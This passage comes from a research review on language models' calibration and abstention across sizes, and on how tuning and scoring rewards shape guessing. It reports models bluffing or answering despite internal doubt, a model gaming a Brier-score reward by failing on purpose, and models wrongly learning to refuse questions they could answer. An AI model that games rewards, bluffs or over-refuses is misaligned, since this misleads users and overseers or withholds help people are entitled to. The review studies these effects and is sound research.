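| Gemma 3, ARC | 1, 4, 12 | 0.69, 0.22, 0.07 | 0.52, 0.54, 0.51 |
| Gemma 3, TruthfulQA | 1, 4, 12 | 0.68, 0.54, 0.26 | 0.49, 0.53, 0.64 |

Much of the improvement in the calibration column comes from higher accuracy and is weak evidence that larger models know better what they know. Shen found that the median stated confidence lay between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both tests and hardly changed with size. The larger models were better calibrated because their accuracy had risen towards that level. The Qwen3 results on MMLU-Pro show the same pattern. If a model is overconfident throughout, its calibration error equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding accuracy to the error gives the average confidence. For the six Qwen3 models, this sum is between 0.90 and 0.93, although accuracy rises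 from 25% to 70%.

AUROC is a better test here because uniformly high confidence can't raise it. It rises with size in both Qwen families, and in Gemma and Llama on MMLU-Pro. But it barely changes for the Llama models on ARC, and Gemma 3 12B answers 89% of the ARC questions correctly with an AUROC of 0.51, close to chance. Qwen3's stated confidence stops improving at about 8 billion parameters, but agreement between its replies keeps getting more informative. The larger models may therefore have information about their own reliability that their stated percentages don't reflect.

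Larger models probably gain some AUROC because fewer of their right answers are lucky guesses. If a model either knows an answer or guesses among ten options, then by a rough calculation about a third of Qwen3-0.6B's right answers would be luck, and its AUROC would reach only 0.83 even if it could tell perfectly which answers it knew. The ceiling for Qwen3-32B would be 0.98. The ceilings differ by 0.15, and the observed agreement AUROCs differ by 0.19. However, the small model gets about 40% of the way from chance to its ceiling and the large one about two thirds, so luck probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

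A third signal in the same study got worse with model size instead of better. Tao and colleagues had another model rate the hedging in each reply, and AUROC fell from 0.76 for Qwen3-0.6B to 0.71 for Qwen3-32B. They attribute this to small models' failure to follow instructions. The rater tended to treat malformed replies as uncertain, and many of those replies were wrong. Counting off-topic text as avoidance has the same problem.

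Other recent results are uneven:

- In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026), average AUROC was 0.76 for Qwen3-14B and 0.80 for Qwen3-32B.
- On questions about audio, *Walking Through Uncertainty* (2026) found that neither Qwen2.5-Omni 3B nor 7B was consistently better calibrated.
- On medical images, *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) put Qwen3-VL-8B ahead of the 2B model by stated confidence (0.60 to 0.56) but behind it by repeated sampling (0.55 to 0.59), with margins of error that overlap.

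Raw models are an exception. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They sampled 50 replies per question, grouped those with the same meaning and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. When raw models answered directly, without writing out their reasoning, nearly all were well calibrated, including those under 1 billion parameters. The researchers used accuracy as a stand-in for scale and found no correlation between it and calibration error.

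Their explanation is that training already pushes a raw model towards calibration. If the model gives 70% probability to answers that are right 60% of the time, it could predict text better by lowering that probability, and training tends to make such easy improvements. They acknowledge that earlier work, including Kadavath's, found that calibration improved with size on multiple-choice questions, where confidence is measured differently.

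This result weakens the claim that self-assessment improves with model size, but it gives some support to the claim that large models' lower abstention rates are justified. If a small and a large model are equally well calibrated and share a threshold, the small one will abstain more only because it can answer fewer questions correctly.

### Abstaining when the question has no answer

The studies above measure confidence, and few of them let the model abstain. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, December 2025) is a benchmark that does. It gave vision-language models views from inside buildings and questions that a person might ask a household robot. Half of the 3,272 questions were answerable, and the other half lacked something essential. For example, a question might ask what is on the white cabinet when there are several.

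Wu and colleagues conclude that scaling improves abstention within the Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL families. Their figures for Qwen3-VL also make it possible to work out how often each model abstained when it should have answered:

| Qwen3-VL Instruct | Abstained when it should | Abstained when it should not |
|---|---|---|
| 2B | 23.6% | 11.9% |
| 4B | 27.9% | 6.7% |
| 8B | 33.9% | 7.5% |
| 32B | 31.3% | 4.5% |

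Correct abstentions peak at 8B, so the trend isn't as smooth as the conclusion suggests. The second column supports the view more strongly, because mistaken abstentions fell by more than half between 2B and 32B while correct ones rose, and a change of threshold alone can't produce both. The results were less encouraging for the versions that reason before replying, whose correct abstentions fell from 25.6% at 2B to 21.7% at 32B.

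The pattern did not hold across architectures. In Wu and colleagues' main comparison, Qwen3-VL-4B correctly abstained on 27.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 22.2% for GPT-5 and 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly abstained on 42.8% and people on 91.2%. The researchers think design and training objectives matter more than parameter count.

A higher abstention rate on unanswerable questions doesn't by itself show better discrimination. When the researchers added a prompt about abstaining to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, its abstention rate rose from 28.6% to 75.9% on the unanswerable half of the questions, but also from about 9% to 58% on the answerable half. The share of questions on which it chose correctly between answering and abstaining fell from 60.0% to 59.1%.

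### What tuning does to the probabilities

Most assistants have had instruction tuning or training on human feedback, and this can distort the probabilities on which the view relies. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that such training harms calibration even when accuracy improves. Kadavath and colleagues found that models they had trained on human feedback looked badly miscalibrated. Raising the temperature of the output probabilities to 2.5, which flattens them by dividing their logarithms by 2.5, largely corrected this on three tests.

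The success of such a simple repair suggests what went wrong. Pretraining penalises a model when its probabilities don't match how often things occur. Feedback training rewards whole replies, which encourages a model to put more probability on whichever reply scores best. Suppose this multiplies the log-odds of every answer by 2.5. A confidence of 0.6 becomes 0.73, 0.7 becomes 0.89 and 0.9 becomes 0.996. These confidences are too high, but their order hasn't changed, so the AUROC stays the same.

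Shen proves that any strictly increasing rescaling of a model's confidence leaves it with the same choices of coverage and risk, because any set of questions selected by a threshold on the old scale can be selected by some threshold on the new one. But the same numerical threshold can correspond to a different chance of being right. In the example, a model with inflated confidence that answers above a threshold of 0.75 answers whenever its chance of being right exceeds 0.61. The model therefore appears more willing to guess than before, though it ranks its answers equally well.

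With more than two options, sharpening can change how questions rank by the model's confidence. If a model splits its probability 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 on one question and 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26 on another, it starts out more confident on the first, but after the same sharpening its top probabilities are 0.51 and 0.70. Tuning may also raise confidence more for some answers than for others. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites evidence that tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

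Recent measurements mostly support the claim that calibration suffers more than ranking, as the title of *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (2024) states. The effect depends on the kind of tuning. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B and found that the one trained to prefer some replies over others was significantly miscalibrated, while the raw version and one trained only to imitate example replies were better calibrated. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* found that training with a simple reward for right answers changed average calibration error and AUROC little.

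The best test across sizes comes from six Qwen3 models that Tao and colleagues measured before and after tuning, here using the probabilities of the words in each reply:

| Qwen3 size | Error before | Error after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.546 | 0.579 | 0.575 | 0.570 |
| 1.7B | 0.435 | 0.539 | 0.560 | 0.616 |
| 4B | 0.324 | 0.418 | 0.573 | 0.654 |
| 8B | 0.310 | 0.363 | 0.565 | 0.572 |
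| 14B | 0.270 | 0.292 | 0.595 | 0.700 |
| 30B (3B active) | 0.253 | 0.269 | 0.558 | 0.733 |

Calibration got worse in all six, while AUROC was flat or higher. This contradicts the study's text, which says that tuning improved both measures by every method. That is true of stated confidence, for which calibration error fell and AUROC rose at every size. The word probabilities are an imperfect measure because they are averaged over the whole reply, including a short explanation, and can be high because the wording is predictable even when the answer is uncertain.

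## The view that training and scoring set the threshold

During training, developers reward a model for some replies and penalise it for others, and the model may learn to answer as readily as those rewards encourage. Willingness to answer would then have no fixed relationship to size, and a developer that rewarded guessing would get models that guess, whatever their size. This fits what Dong and colleagues found with tool use, where two Mistral releases of equal size erred in opposite directions and models from the same developer tended to have similar criteria.

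Kalai and colleagues make the fullest case for this view. They argue that pretraining leaves a model prone to errors on rare facts, and that the usual grading methods then teach it to guess at those facts instead of saying it doesn't know.

### Errors on facts seen once or never

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. One might expect a model that has read only true statements to write only true statements. Kalai and colleagues show why it won't by comparing writing with an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid. Suppose a test mixes equal numbers of true statements from the training text and random false ones. A language model can take this test if one counts a statement as "judged valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible false statements. With V for the number of valid ones,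 they prove that

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − V/E − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which pretraining tends to keep small. V/E is also small for most facts, because they have many more wrong answers than right ones. So a model that can't tell true statements from false ones about a subject will also write false ones.

Birthdays are such a subject, since no pattern connects people to dates. A model can memorise Einstein's birthday, which appears in many places, but it can only guess at one that it has never seen. To estimate how often this happens, Kalai and colleagues use an idea of Alan Turing's: the share of a sample that appears exactly once approximates the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai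 and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, first proved a bound of this kind, and the later paper extends it to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". With s for the share seen once and N for the number of training examples, the later bound is

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For birthdays, E is 364. If we assume 100 million training examples, the two middle terms add up to about 0.02, so the minimum error rate is 18% before allowing for miscalibration.

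This formula doesn't include the number of parameters, and a larger model can't learn a birthday that its training text never mentioned. Size can affect other errors, because a model too simple for its task will fail even when there is a pattern to learn. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that predicts each word from the previous two. It can't determine whether "lost it and was completely out of" should end in "her mind" or "his mind", so it errs at least half the time.

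A program could avoid errors by looking up answers in a database and saying "I don't know" when it found none. But pretraining won't produce such a program, because the program's probabilities wouldn't match those of ordinary text. The habit of abstaining therefore has to come from later training.

### Why guessing scores better

Most tests of language models award a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". Under Chow's rule, guessing then beats abstaining at any confidence above zero. On 1,000 questions about birthdays a model hasn't learned, naming random dates would score about 3 points and produce about 997 errors, while abstaining would score nothing. If two models have learned the same facts, the one that always guesses will outrank the one that abstains when uncertain.

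Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests from prominent leaderboards and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know", including the multiple-choice tests GPQA and MMLU-Pro, the programming test SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. An "I don't know" might score 3 or 4 for being unhelpful, while a fair reply that contains hallucinations could score 5 or 6. Language models grade four of the ten tests and sometimes mark wrong answers as correct, which further rewards bluffing.

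The survey covers only ten tests, and the wider collection behind one of the leaderboards includes some that do credit "I don't know". It is still good evidence of what the most visible tests reward, but weaker evidence of why any particular model guesses. That depends on how far the model's developer trained or selected it to score well on such tests, and developers disclose little about this.

Kalai and colleagues want each question to state a confidence target. For example, the model might be instructed to answer only if it is more than 90% confident, because a mistake loses 9 points. Several national exams work this way, including India's engineering entrance exam and, in earlier years, the American SAT. The researchers want these targets in mainstream tests such as SWE-bench, since they expect a separate hallucination test to have little influence while the main scores still reward guessing.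 One model could do best at every stated target if it adjusts its behaviour to each one.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of their paper published in *Nature* in 2026, tests how scoring affects the appeal of a simple remedy. The model answers each question twice and abstains if the answers disagree. On SimpleQA this lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer pursuing accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated the scoring, the remedy raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30 with a one-point penalty for errors. When errors lost no points, the score rose from 0.50 to 0.51 because the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

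### Small models that know their limits

In an article that accompanied the 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues argue that a model does not have to be large to avoid hallucinating. A small model that has learned no Māori can abstain when asked a question in Māori, while a model that has learned some has the harder task of estimating how likely its answer is to be correct. They add that being calibrated takes much less computation than being accurate.

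The example is convincing when a model has no knowledge of a subject and that lack is easy to detect. On most subjects, though, a small model also has partial knowledge, so it must separate the questions it can answer correctly from those it can't. The AUROC results within open families suggest that small models are usually no better at this than large ones, and often worse. The point about calibration doesn't change that, because a calibrated model's confidence may still fail to distinguish the questions it should answer from those it should skip.

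### Two OpenAI models that know about equally much

The same article compares two of OpenAI's small reasoning models, o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-thinking-mini, on SimpleQA. Their accuracy was similar, but the newer model abstained on 52% of the questions and the older one on 1%. Comparing how much the models know also requires a run in which they must answer every question. The *Nature* version includes such a run, testing o4-mini and GPT-5-mini twice, once with the ordinary questions and once with an instruction always to give a best guess.

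| SimpleQA run | Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 article | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| 2025 article | GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| *Nature*, ordinary questions | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| *Nature*, ordinary questions | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| *Nature*, told to guess | o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| *Nature*, told to guess | GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

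When both models guess, they get nearly the same share right, so a difference in knowledge can't explain the gap of about 60 points in abstention. One can estimate their criteria by assuming that a model would also get right, when guessing, every question it gets right when free to abstain. GPT-5-mini then answers about 73% of the questions it could get right and 27% of those it could not, which gives a d' of 1.25 and a criterion of zero. The older model answers nearly all of the questions it could get right and 96% of those it could not, so its criterion is about −1.8 or lower.

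This is strong evidence that the threshold can change a lot while knowledge stays about the same. For comparison, the small and large Claude 3 models differ by 36 points in abstention on the same test. The OpenAI result is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI has not disclosed the size of either of its models or what it changed in training.

The older reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview also abstained more often than the GPT-4o pair. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* tentatively attributes this to reasoning, which may help a model recognise when it doesn't know. But o4-mini also reasons and hardly ever abstains, so reasoning alone doesn't make a model cautious.

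### What reasoning training does to abstention

*AbstentionBench* covers a much wider range of questions. Researchers at Meta combined 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer directly. Some have no known answer, rest on a false premise or ask for an opinion. Others leave out essential information, such as a dog's weight when the question is how much prednisone to give it at 5 mg per kilogram. The researchers made further examples by deleting the background from maths and science problems and keeping only the final question. A Llama model judged whether each reply abstained, with 88% accuracy against human labels.

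Model size had almost no effect on how often, on average, Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters abstained when they should have. This result is expected if training and scoring set the threshold and Meta trained all three models in much the same way. But the average may hide opposite trends. Across the models tested, more accurate models tended to abstain more on incomplete maths problems but less on questions about events after their training. Many of the questions also test whether a model detects a fault in the question, which is different from detecting that it doesn't know a fact.

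Reasoning training had a clearer effect. The drop described for Llama also appeared in a reasoning model based on Qwen. Abstention fell by 24% on average across the two models, and it fell even in maths and science, the subjects they were trained on. Letting the Qwen-based model reason for longer raised its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or fell. Both models often expressed doubt while reasoning and then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models represent internally that a problem has no solution but fail to abstain. This suggests that the models answered despite having the evidence they needed to abstain.

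The researchers traced part of the loss to one stage in the training of Tülu 3, a model whose developers released a copy after each stage. Its abstention mostly improved as it was trained on example replies and then on preferences between replies, although it got worse at spotting missing context. Abstention then declined in the last stage, which applies right-or-wrong grading directly by rewarding answers that a program can check. The researchers suspect the reward, but the choice of questions may also contribute, since training only on problems with checkable answers includes none that the model should decline.

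### Changing the reward and keeping the size

A cleaner test trains the same model on the same questions with different rewards. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, did this with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out replies and learns from their scores. One reward gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including an abstention. The other gave 0 for an abstention. These are the results on CRAG, a set of factual questions, without access to documents:

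| Model | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None added | 30.6% | 48.1% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Right-or-wrong reward | 35.3% | 64.5% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Three-way reward | 24.9% | 8.7% | 66.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None added | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Right-or-wrong reward | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Three-way reward | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% |

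Changing only the reward took Qwen from almost never abstaining to abstaining two thirds of the time. The team credits the three-way reward with teaching models to recognise what they don't know, and a rough calculation supports this. Assuming the right-or-wrong version shows what Llama could answer when forced, the three-way reward moved its criterion from about −1.1 to −0.4 and raised its d' from 0.8 to 1.9. Training can therefore change both the threshold and how well the model judges what it knows.

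Wei, Yang and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. If that reward is a, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the probability of being right exceeds (1 + a)/2. Rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 therefore give thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. (*TIAR* (2026) derives the threshold of 0.5.) When Llama could consult documents, its abstention rate rose roughly in step with the reward, from 15.4% to 24.0% to 33.7% of the questions.

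In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), Qwen3-4B abstained on 3% of maths problems before training. Afterwards it abstained on 99.9%, 98.8% or 0.6%, depending on which of three rewards it was trained with. The 98.8% came from the Brier score, which penalises the squared gap between a model's confidence and the outcome. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, show how such a reward can backfire. A model that has a 30% chance of being right and reports 30% confidence scores 0.79 out of 1 on average. If it ensures that it fails and reports 0%, it scores 1. This may be why Qwen3-4B abstained on almost every problem after training with the Brier score.

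A penalty can also produce a different threshold from the one its designer intended. GRPO, a common training method, has the model write a group of replies to each question and compares their scores, scaled by how much the scores vary. Che and colleagues prove that once the model rarely answers, this scaling means the size of the penalty no longer affects what the model learns. A penalty of 4.5 points should put the threshold at 0.82, but the model then learns to answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong.

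### Whether size decides how well models learn the lesson

The main objection to this view is that the same reward may lead to different thresholds in a small model and a large one, because the large one knows more. Under the right-or-wrong reward, a group of replies with no right answer provides no training signal in GRPO, because wrong answers and abstentions score the same. Suppose a small model has a 2% chance of answering some hard questions correctly and a large one has a 10% chance. In a group of eight attempts, the small model gets at least one right 15% of the time and the large one 57%, so the large model should learn sooner to guess. Under a three-way reward, groups of only wrong answers and abstentions train a model to abstain, and a small model will tend to produce more of these groups. *KARL* (2026) found that they largely determine what models learn about abstaining.

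The evidence from released models is mixed. The flat result for Llama 3.1 suggests that size matters little, and *AbstentionBench* reports that the Tülu training stages had consistent effects at 70 billion parameters. However, abstention on SimpleQA fell with size in the o1 pair but not in the GPT-4o pair, so the effect of size may depend on training, though o1-preview's greater knowledge could also explain part of the drop.

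In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), raising the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0.3 affected the smaller model more. On multiple-choice medical questions, Granite-3.3-2B went from never abstaining to always abstaining, while Qwen3-4B reached only 41%. This difference may not be due to size, because the models come from different developers and Qwen answered more questions correctly. On open-ended questions, reinforcement learning alone failed to reduce hallucination because the models said "I don't know" too rarely beforehand to be rewarded for it. How often a model abstains before reinforcement learning can therefore matter as well as its size.

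Che and colleagues make the most direct comparison, using two sizes of Qwen2.5. They gave each model a point for a right answer, a penalty for a wrong one and nothing for abstaining. With their mix of easy and hard questions, answering everything would lose points. Ideally a model would keep answering the easy questions and decline the hard ones, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model stopped answering both. On 500 easy questions, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps, in all three runs. It still knew the answers, since it got 94% to 97% right when forced to answer. When the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the model kept answering the easy ones, so the penalties on the hard questions had caused it to stop.

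The collapse tends to last because a model that never answers can't learn that answering would increase its reward. If it answers with probability p, the learning signal for that choice is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.0001 at p = 0.0001. Developers usually add a term that pulls a model back towards its original behaviour, but Che and colleagues prove that the same factor weakens this pull.

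The 7-billion-parameter model's probability of answering the easy questions collapsed just as quickly and stayed near zero for about 6,000 steps. The median then returned to 1.0, though the mean reached only 0.65. The smaller model had not recovered after 8,000 steps. Size made no difference to how quickly the models wrongly learned to abstain, but it may have helped the larger one recover.

The larger model also did better when Che and colleagues required an answer and a confidence for every question and applied the threshold only afterwards. It ended with 98% coverage, compared with about 80% for the smaller model. The researchers attribute the smaller model's lower coverage to the simple probe that read out its confidence. Both results for the larger model come from single runs. The larger model also began the penalty training more cautious, answering only 51% of the questions it could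 get right when it had the option to abstain, which may partly explain its recovery.

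## The view that knowledge itself breeds overconfidence

People also claim to know things they don't, even though no leaderboard rewards them for it. A fourth view is that knowledge itself is partly the cause. Someone who knows a lot about a subject finds most questions on it familiar, and may mistake that familiarity for knowing the answer. If language models work in a similar way, a larger model will attempt more questions it can't get right, because it has learned something about nearly everything users ask.

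The view predicts that models will make errors about subjects they partly know. A small model that learned nothing about a minor painter in training has little reason to offer her birthplace, but a larger one may have learned about her style, her teachers and her best-known picture, and then supply a birthplace it doesn't know.

Most of the evidence comes from psychology, and it is weaker than it first looks because some of the best-known studies measured how much people thought they knew rather than how much they actually knew.

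### Claiming to know things that don't exist

Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015), in *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, asked people how much they knew about personal finance and how well they knew 15 finance terms, three of which were invented, including "pre-rated stocks" and "annualized credit". People who thought they knew more about finance claimed more knowledge of the invented terms, whatever their actual knowledge. In a second study, the link was specific to the subject, so people who thought they knew biology over-claimed in biology. The link persisted in a third study, which warned participants that some of the terms were fictitious.

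These results are correlations, but a final experiment, reported in *Overclaiming* (Bownds, 2015), tested the cause. Some participants took an easy geography quiz and others a difficult one. The easy quiz made people feel more expert, and they were then more likely to say they knew places that don't exist. This is good evidence that thinking oneself an expert leads to over-claiming. But the quiz presumably taught participants very little geography, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about the effect of actual expertise.

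Studying real knowledge requires measuring it separately from the tendency to claim it. *The Over-Claiming Technique* (Paulhus, Harms and colleagues, 2003) does this with a questionnaire of 150 names, events, works and products in ten categories, each with 12 real items and three plausible inventions. Respondents rate their familiarity with each item from 0 ("never heard of it") to 6 ("know it very well"). Claiming a real item is a hit and claiming an invented one is a false alarm, so the formulas for d' and c apply. The researchers average each measure across the six possible cut-offs on the scale. They reverse the sign of c so that a high score means a readiness to claim.

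In their first main study, 137 students gave a rating above 0 to 44% of the real items and 25% of the invented ones. These averages correspond to a d' of about 0.5 and a c of about +0.4. Under the usual sign convention, the positive c means the students were somewhat reluctant to claim familiarity, even though they claimed it for a quarter of the invented items.

Sensitivity predicted the students' IQ scores (a standardised coefficient of 0.52) but not their narcissism. Readiness to claim predicted narcissism (0.35) and was only weakly related to IQ (0.17). The correlation between sensitivity and readiness, which bears most directly on this view, was 0.21. Students who knew more claimed slightly more readily, but knowledge accounted for only about 4% of the variation in readiness.

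Students' readiness to claim knowledge also changed with what they were told. In a study of 239 students, a warning that some items didn't exist reduced it. Another 76 students, all given the same kind of warning, over-claimed more when researchers asked them to make a good impression. Neither instruction changed what the students knew, so these shifts resemble the effect of rewards on a language model more than an effect of size.

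Earlier researchers had counted only claims to know invented items, and Paulhus and colleagues objected that this count often rises with the number of real items a person claims to know. *PhantomBench* has the same limitation as a test of language models. It asks only about concepts that don't exist, so it can't show whether a model that fabricates more also recognises more real concepts.

### More information and narrower intervals

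Stuart Oskamp's *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments* (1965) is the classic study of how additional information affects confidence. He gave 32 judges, including clinical psychologists and students, a man's case history in four instalments. After each instalment they answered the same 25 questions about him, each with five options. Their average confidence rose from 33% to 53%, while their accuracy went from 26% to 28%, not far above the 20% expected from guessing.

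Oskamp's result fits the view very well, but mainly because the extra information was nearly useless for answering the questions. A larger model's extra knowledge does make it more accurate, so studies in which the experts actually know more are more relevant.

McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, gave 40 questions to 92 students at the University of California San Diego and 43 information technology professionals. Half the questions were about the university and half about the IT industry, so each group served as experts on one half and novices on the other. For each question, participants wrote down a low and a high value so that they were 90% confident the true value lay between them.

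On questions whose answer was a percentage, the experts' intervals contained the truth 44% of the time and the novices' 41%, a difference small enough to be chance. The midpoints of the experts' intervals were closer to the truth, which shows that they knew more, but their intervals were also narrower, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

If errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, the hit rate depends only on the ratio of the interval's half-width to the standard deviation of the errors, so an expert who halves both has the same hit rate as before. A hit rate of 44% corresponds to a half-width of 0.58 standard deviations and one of 90% to 1.64, so the experts would have needed intervals nearly three times as wide to reach 90%.

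On questions that asked for a quantity, experts' intervals contained the truth slightly more often than novices' did, at 43% to 36%. McKenzie and colleagues suspect this is an exception, caused by the students' trouble with the enormous figures in the IT questions, whose true values averaged more than 27 billion. Another 136 students, who were given a description of the percentage questions, expected experts' intervals to contain the truth 75% of the time. Users who assume that a larger model's confident answers are more trustworthy could be making a similar mistake.

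Other studies reviewed in the same paper point in different directions:

- Currency experts and well-informed novices had similar hit rates, between 40% and 56%, when they gave 90% intervals for exchange rates.
- Graduate students in finance were more overconfident about share prices than undergraduates.
- Professional auditors' 98% intervals for account balances contained the truth 93% of the time, although the experimenters had first trained them in probability.

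These results suggest that knowledge often fails to eliminate overconfidence. This is a weaker claim than that knowledge causes overconfidence, but it is still interesting for abstention, because abstaining is like giving an interval too wide to be informative. If larger models behaved like the experts in this study, they would abstain less as they learned more, and about the same share of their answers would be wrong.

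### Experts who are well calibrated

Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff asked *Do Those Who Know More Also Know More about How Much They Know?* in a 1977 paper of that title, and their answer was a qualified yes. People were best calibrated when they got about 80% of the questions right, and training them on an unfamiliar task improved both their accuracy and their calibration. But their confidence generally varied too little with how much they knew.

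Weather forecasters are the standard example of well-calibrated experts. When they give a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* cites research on forecasters as evidence that extensive practice with immediate, unambiguous feedback reduces overconfidence. It adds that life seldom provides such feedback. A clinician may wait years to learn whether a judgement was right, or never find out.

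In pretraining, a language model gets immediate feedback on every prediction, so its position is closer to the forecaster's than to the clinician's. This is consistent with Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that most raw models, large and small, are well calibrated. An assistant's bad calibration may therefore come more from its later tuning than from its knowledge.

An expert can be better calibrated than a nonexpert and still be bad at abstaining. *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts* compared experts and nonexperts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. The experts were less overconfident overall and more confident when they were right, but they were at least as confident as the nonexperts when they were wrong. Both groups scored about equally low on resolution, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A wrong answer held with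 high confidence will pass almost any threshold, so an expert like this might abstain on few of the questions they would get wrong.

### How random error can look like overconfidence

The hard-easy effect also complicates comparisons between people who know different amounts. People tend to look overconfident on hard sets of questions and underconfident on easy ones. For questions with two possible answers, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found that the switch from overconfidence to underconfidence came when people got about 75% right. An expert finds the same questions easier than a novice does, so this effect would tend to make the expert look less overconfident, even if both judged their own knowledge equally well.

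Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) argued in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* that random error alone can produce patterns like this. Suppose that a woman's private confidence is perfectly calibrated and that she reports it as 50%, 75% or 100%, but one time in five she reports a neighbouring level by mistake. On a hard set of questions, where she has to guess, her slips can only go up, so she reports 55% confidence on average and gets 50% right. On an easy set, where she knows every answer, her slips can only go down, so she reports 95% on average and gets 100% right. Her slips alone make her appear overconfident on the hard set and underconfident on the easy one.

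The same slips affect abstention. Suppose she answers 100 questions at each of the three levels, and slips from the middle level go up or down equally often. She will report 100% confidence on 90 questions and get about 97% of them right. Some questions will pass a threshold on her reported confidence even though her real confidence was lower, so her errors there come from noise, not from a general tendency to overrate what she knows.

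Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, also point out that luck affects measured overconfidence. Researchers calculate overconfidence as average confidence minus the share of right answers, so bad luck on the questions lowers the score and raises measured overconfidence by the same amount. Suppose four people each have a true accuracy of 75% and report 75% confidence, but by chance score 80%, 70%, 80% and 70%. The two low scorers will appear overconfident by five points and the two high scorers underconfident by five.

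After allowing for this problem and for the ends of the confidence scale, Juslin and colleagues found that the hard-easy effect almost disappeared from studies of two-choice general-knowledge questions. They also found that sets of questions that researchers chose gave different results from representative samples, and that difficulty alone didn't explain the difference. This is relevant to SimpleQA because its writers also selected questions for difficulty.

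Harvey (1997) objected in *Confidence in judgment* that supporters of the random-error explanation seem to use "overconfidence" to mean something quite different from what cognitive psychologists had set out to explain. Showing that random error can produce the pattern also doesn't show how much of the pattern it produced in any given experiment.

Overconfidence in language models is usually measured as the gap between stated confidence and accuracy. In the Qwen3 family, this gap shrank with size because accuracy rose while stated confidence hardly changed. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that greater knowledge made these models more overconfident.

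### Recognising the subject but missing the details

The way models handle partial knowledge gives the view more support. *KGHaluBench* picks subjects at random from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and prompts models to write an overview of about 200 words that includes three specified details. For Robin Williams, these might be his occupation, place of birth and children. An automated check first tests whether the reply describes the right subject, then whether it gives each detail correctly.

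When they didn't abstain, models with 8 to 32 billion parameters described the wrong subject in 55% of replies, compared with 12% for the larger commercial models. The share of wrong details fell less steeply, from about 52% to 27%. Even the more capable models got exactly one detail wrong in roughly 40% of replies.

That comparison mixes models from different developers and generations, but the results also include several closer pairs. In each cell of the table below, the smaller model's number comes first. The last column combines the published rates, assuming three details for every subject the model recognised.

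| Models | Abstained | Recognised the subject | Details wrong or missing, if recognised | Such details per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, 120b | 56%, 39% | 22%, 47% | 52%, 42% | 35, 60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 405B | 31%, 38% | 39%, 55% | 52%, 27% | 61, 46 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1 | 0.4%, 0.3% | 78%, 89% | 38%, 29% | 88, 76 |
| GPT-5-mini, GPT-5 | 50%, 10% | 46%, 83% | 28%, 24% | 39, 59 |
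| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Pro | 1%, 2% | 77%, 84% | 34%, 27% | 80, 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Opus 4.1 | 49%, 37% | 44%, 57% | 33%, 29% | 43, 49 |

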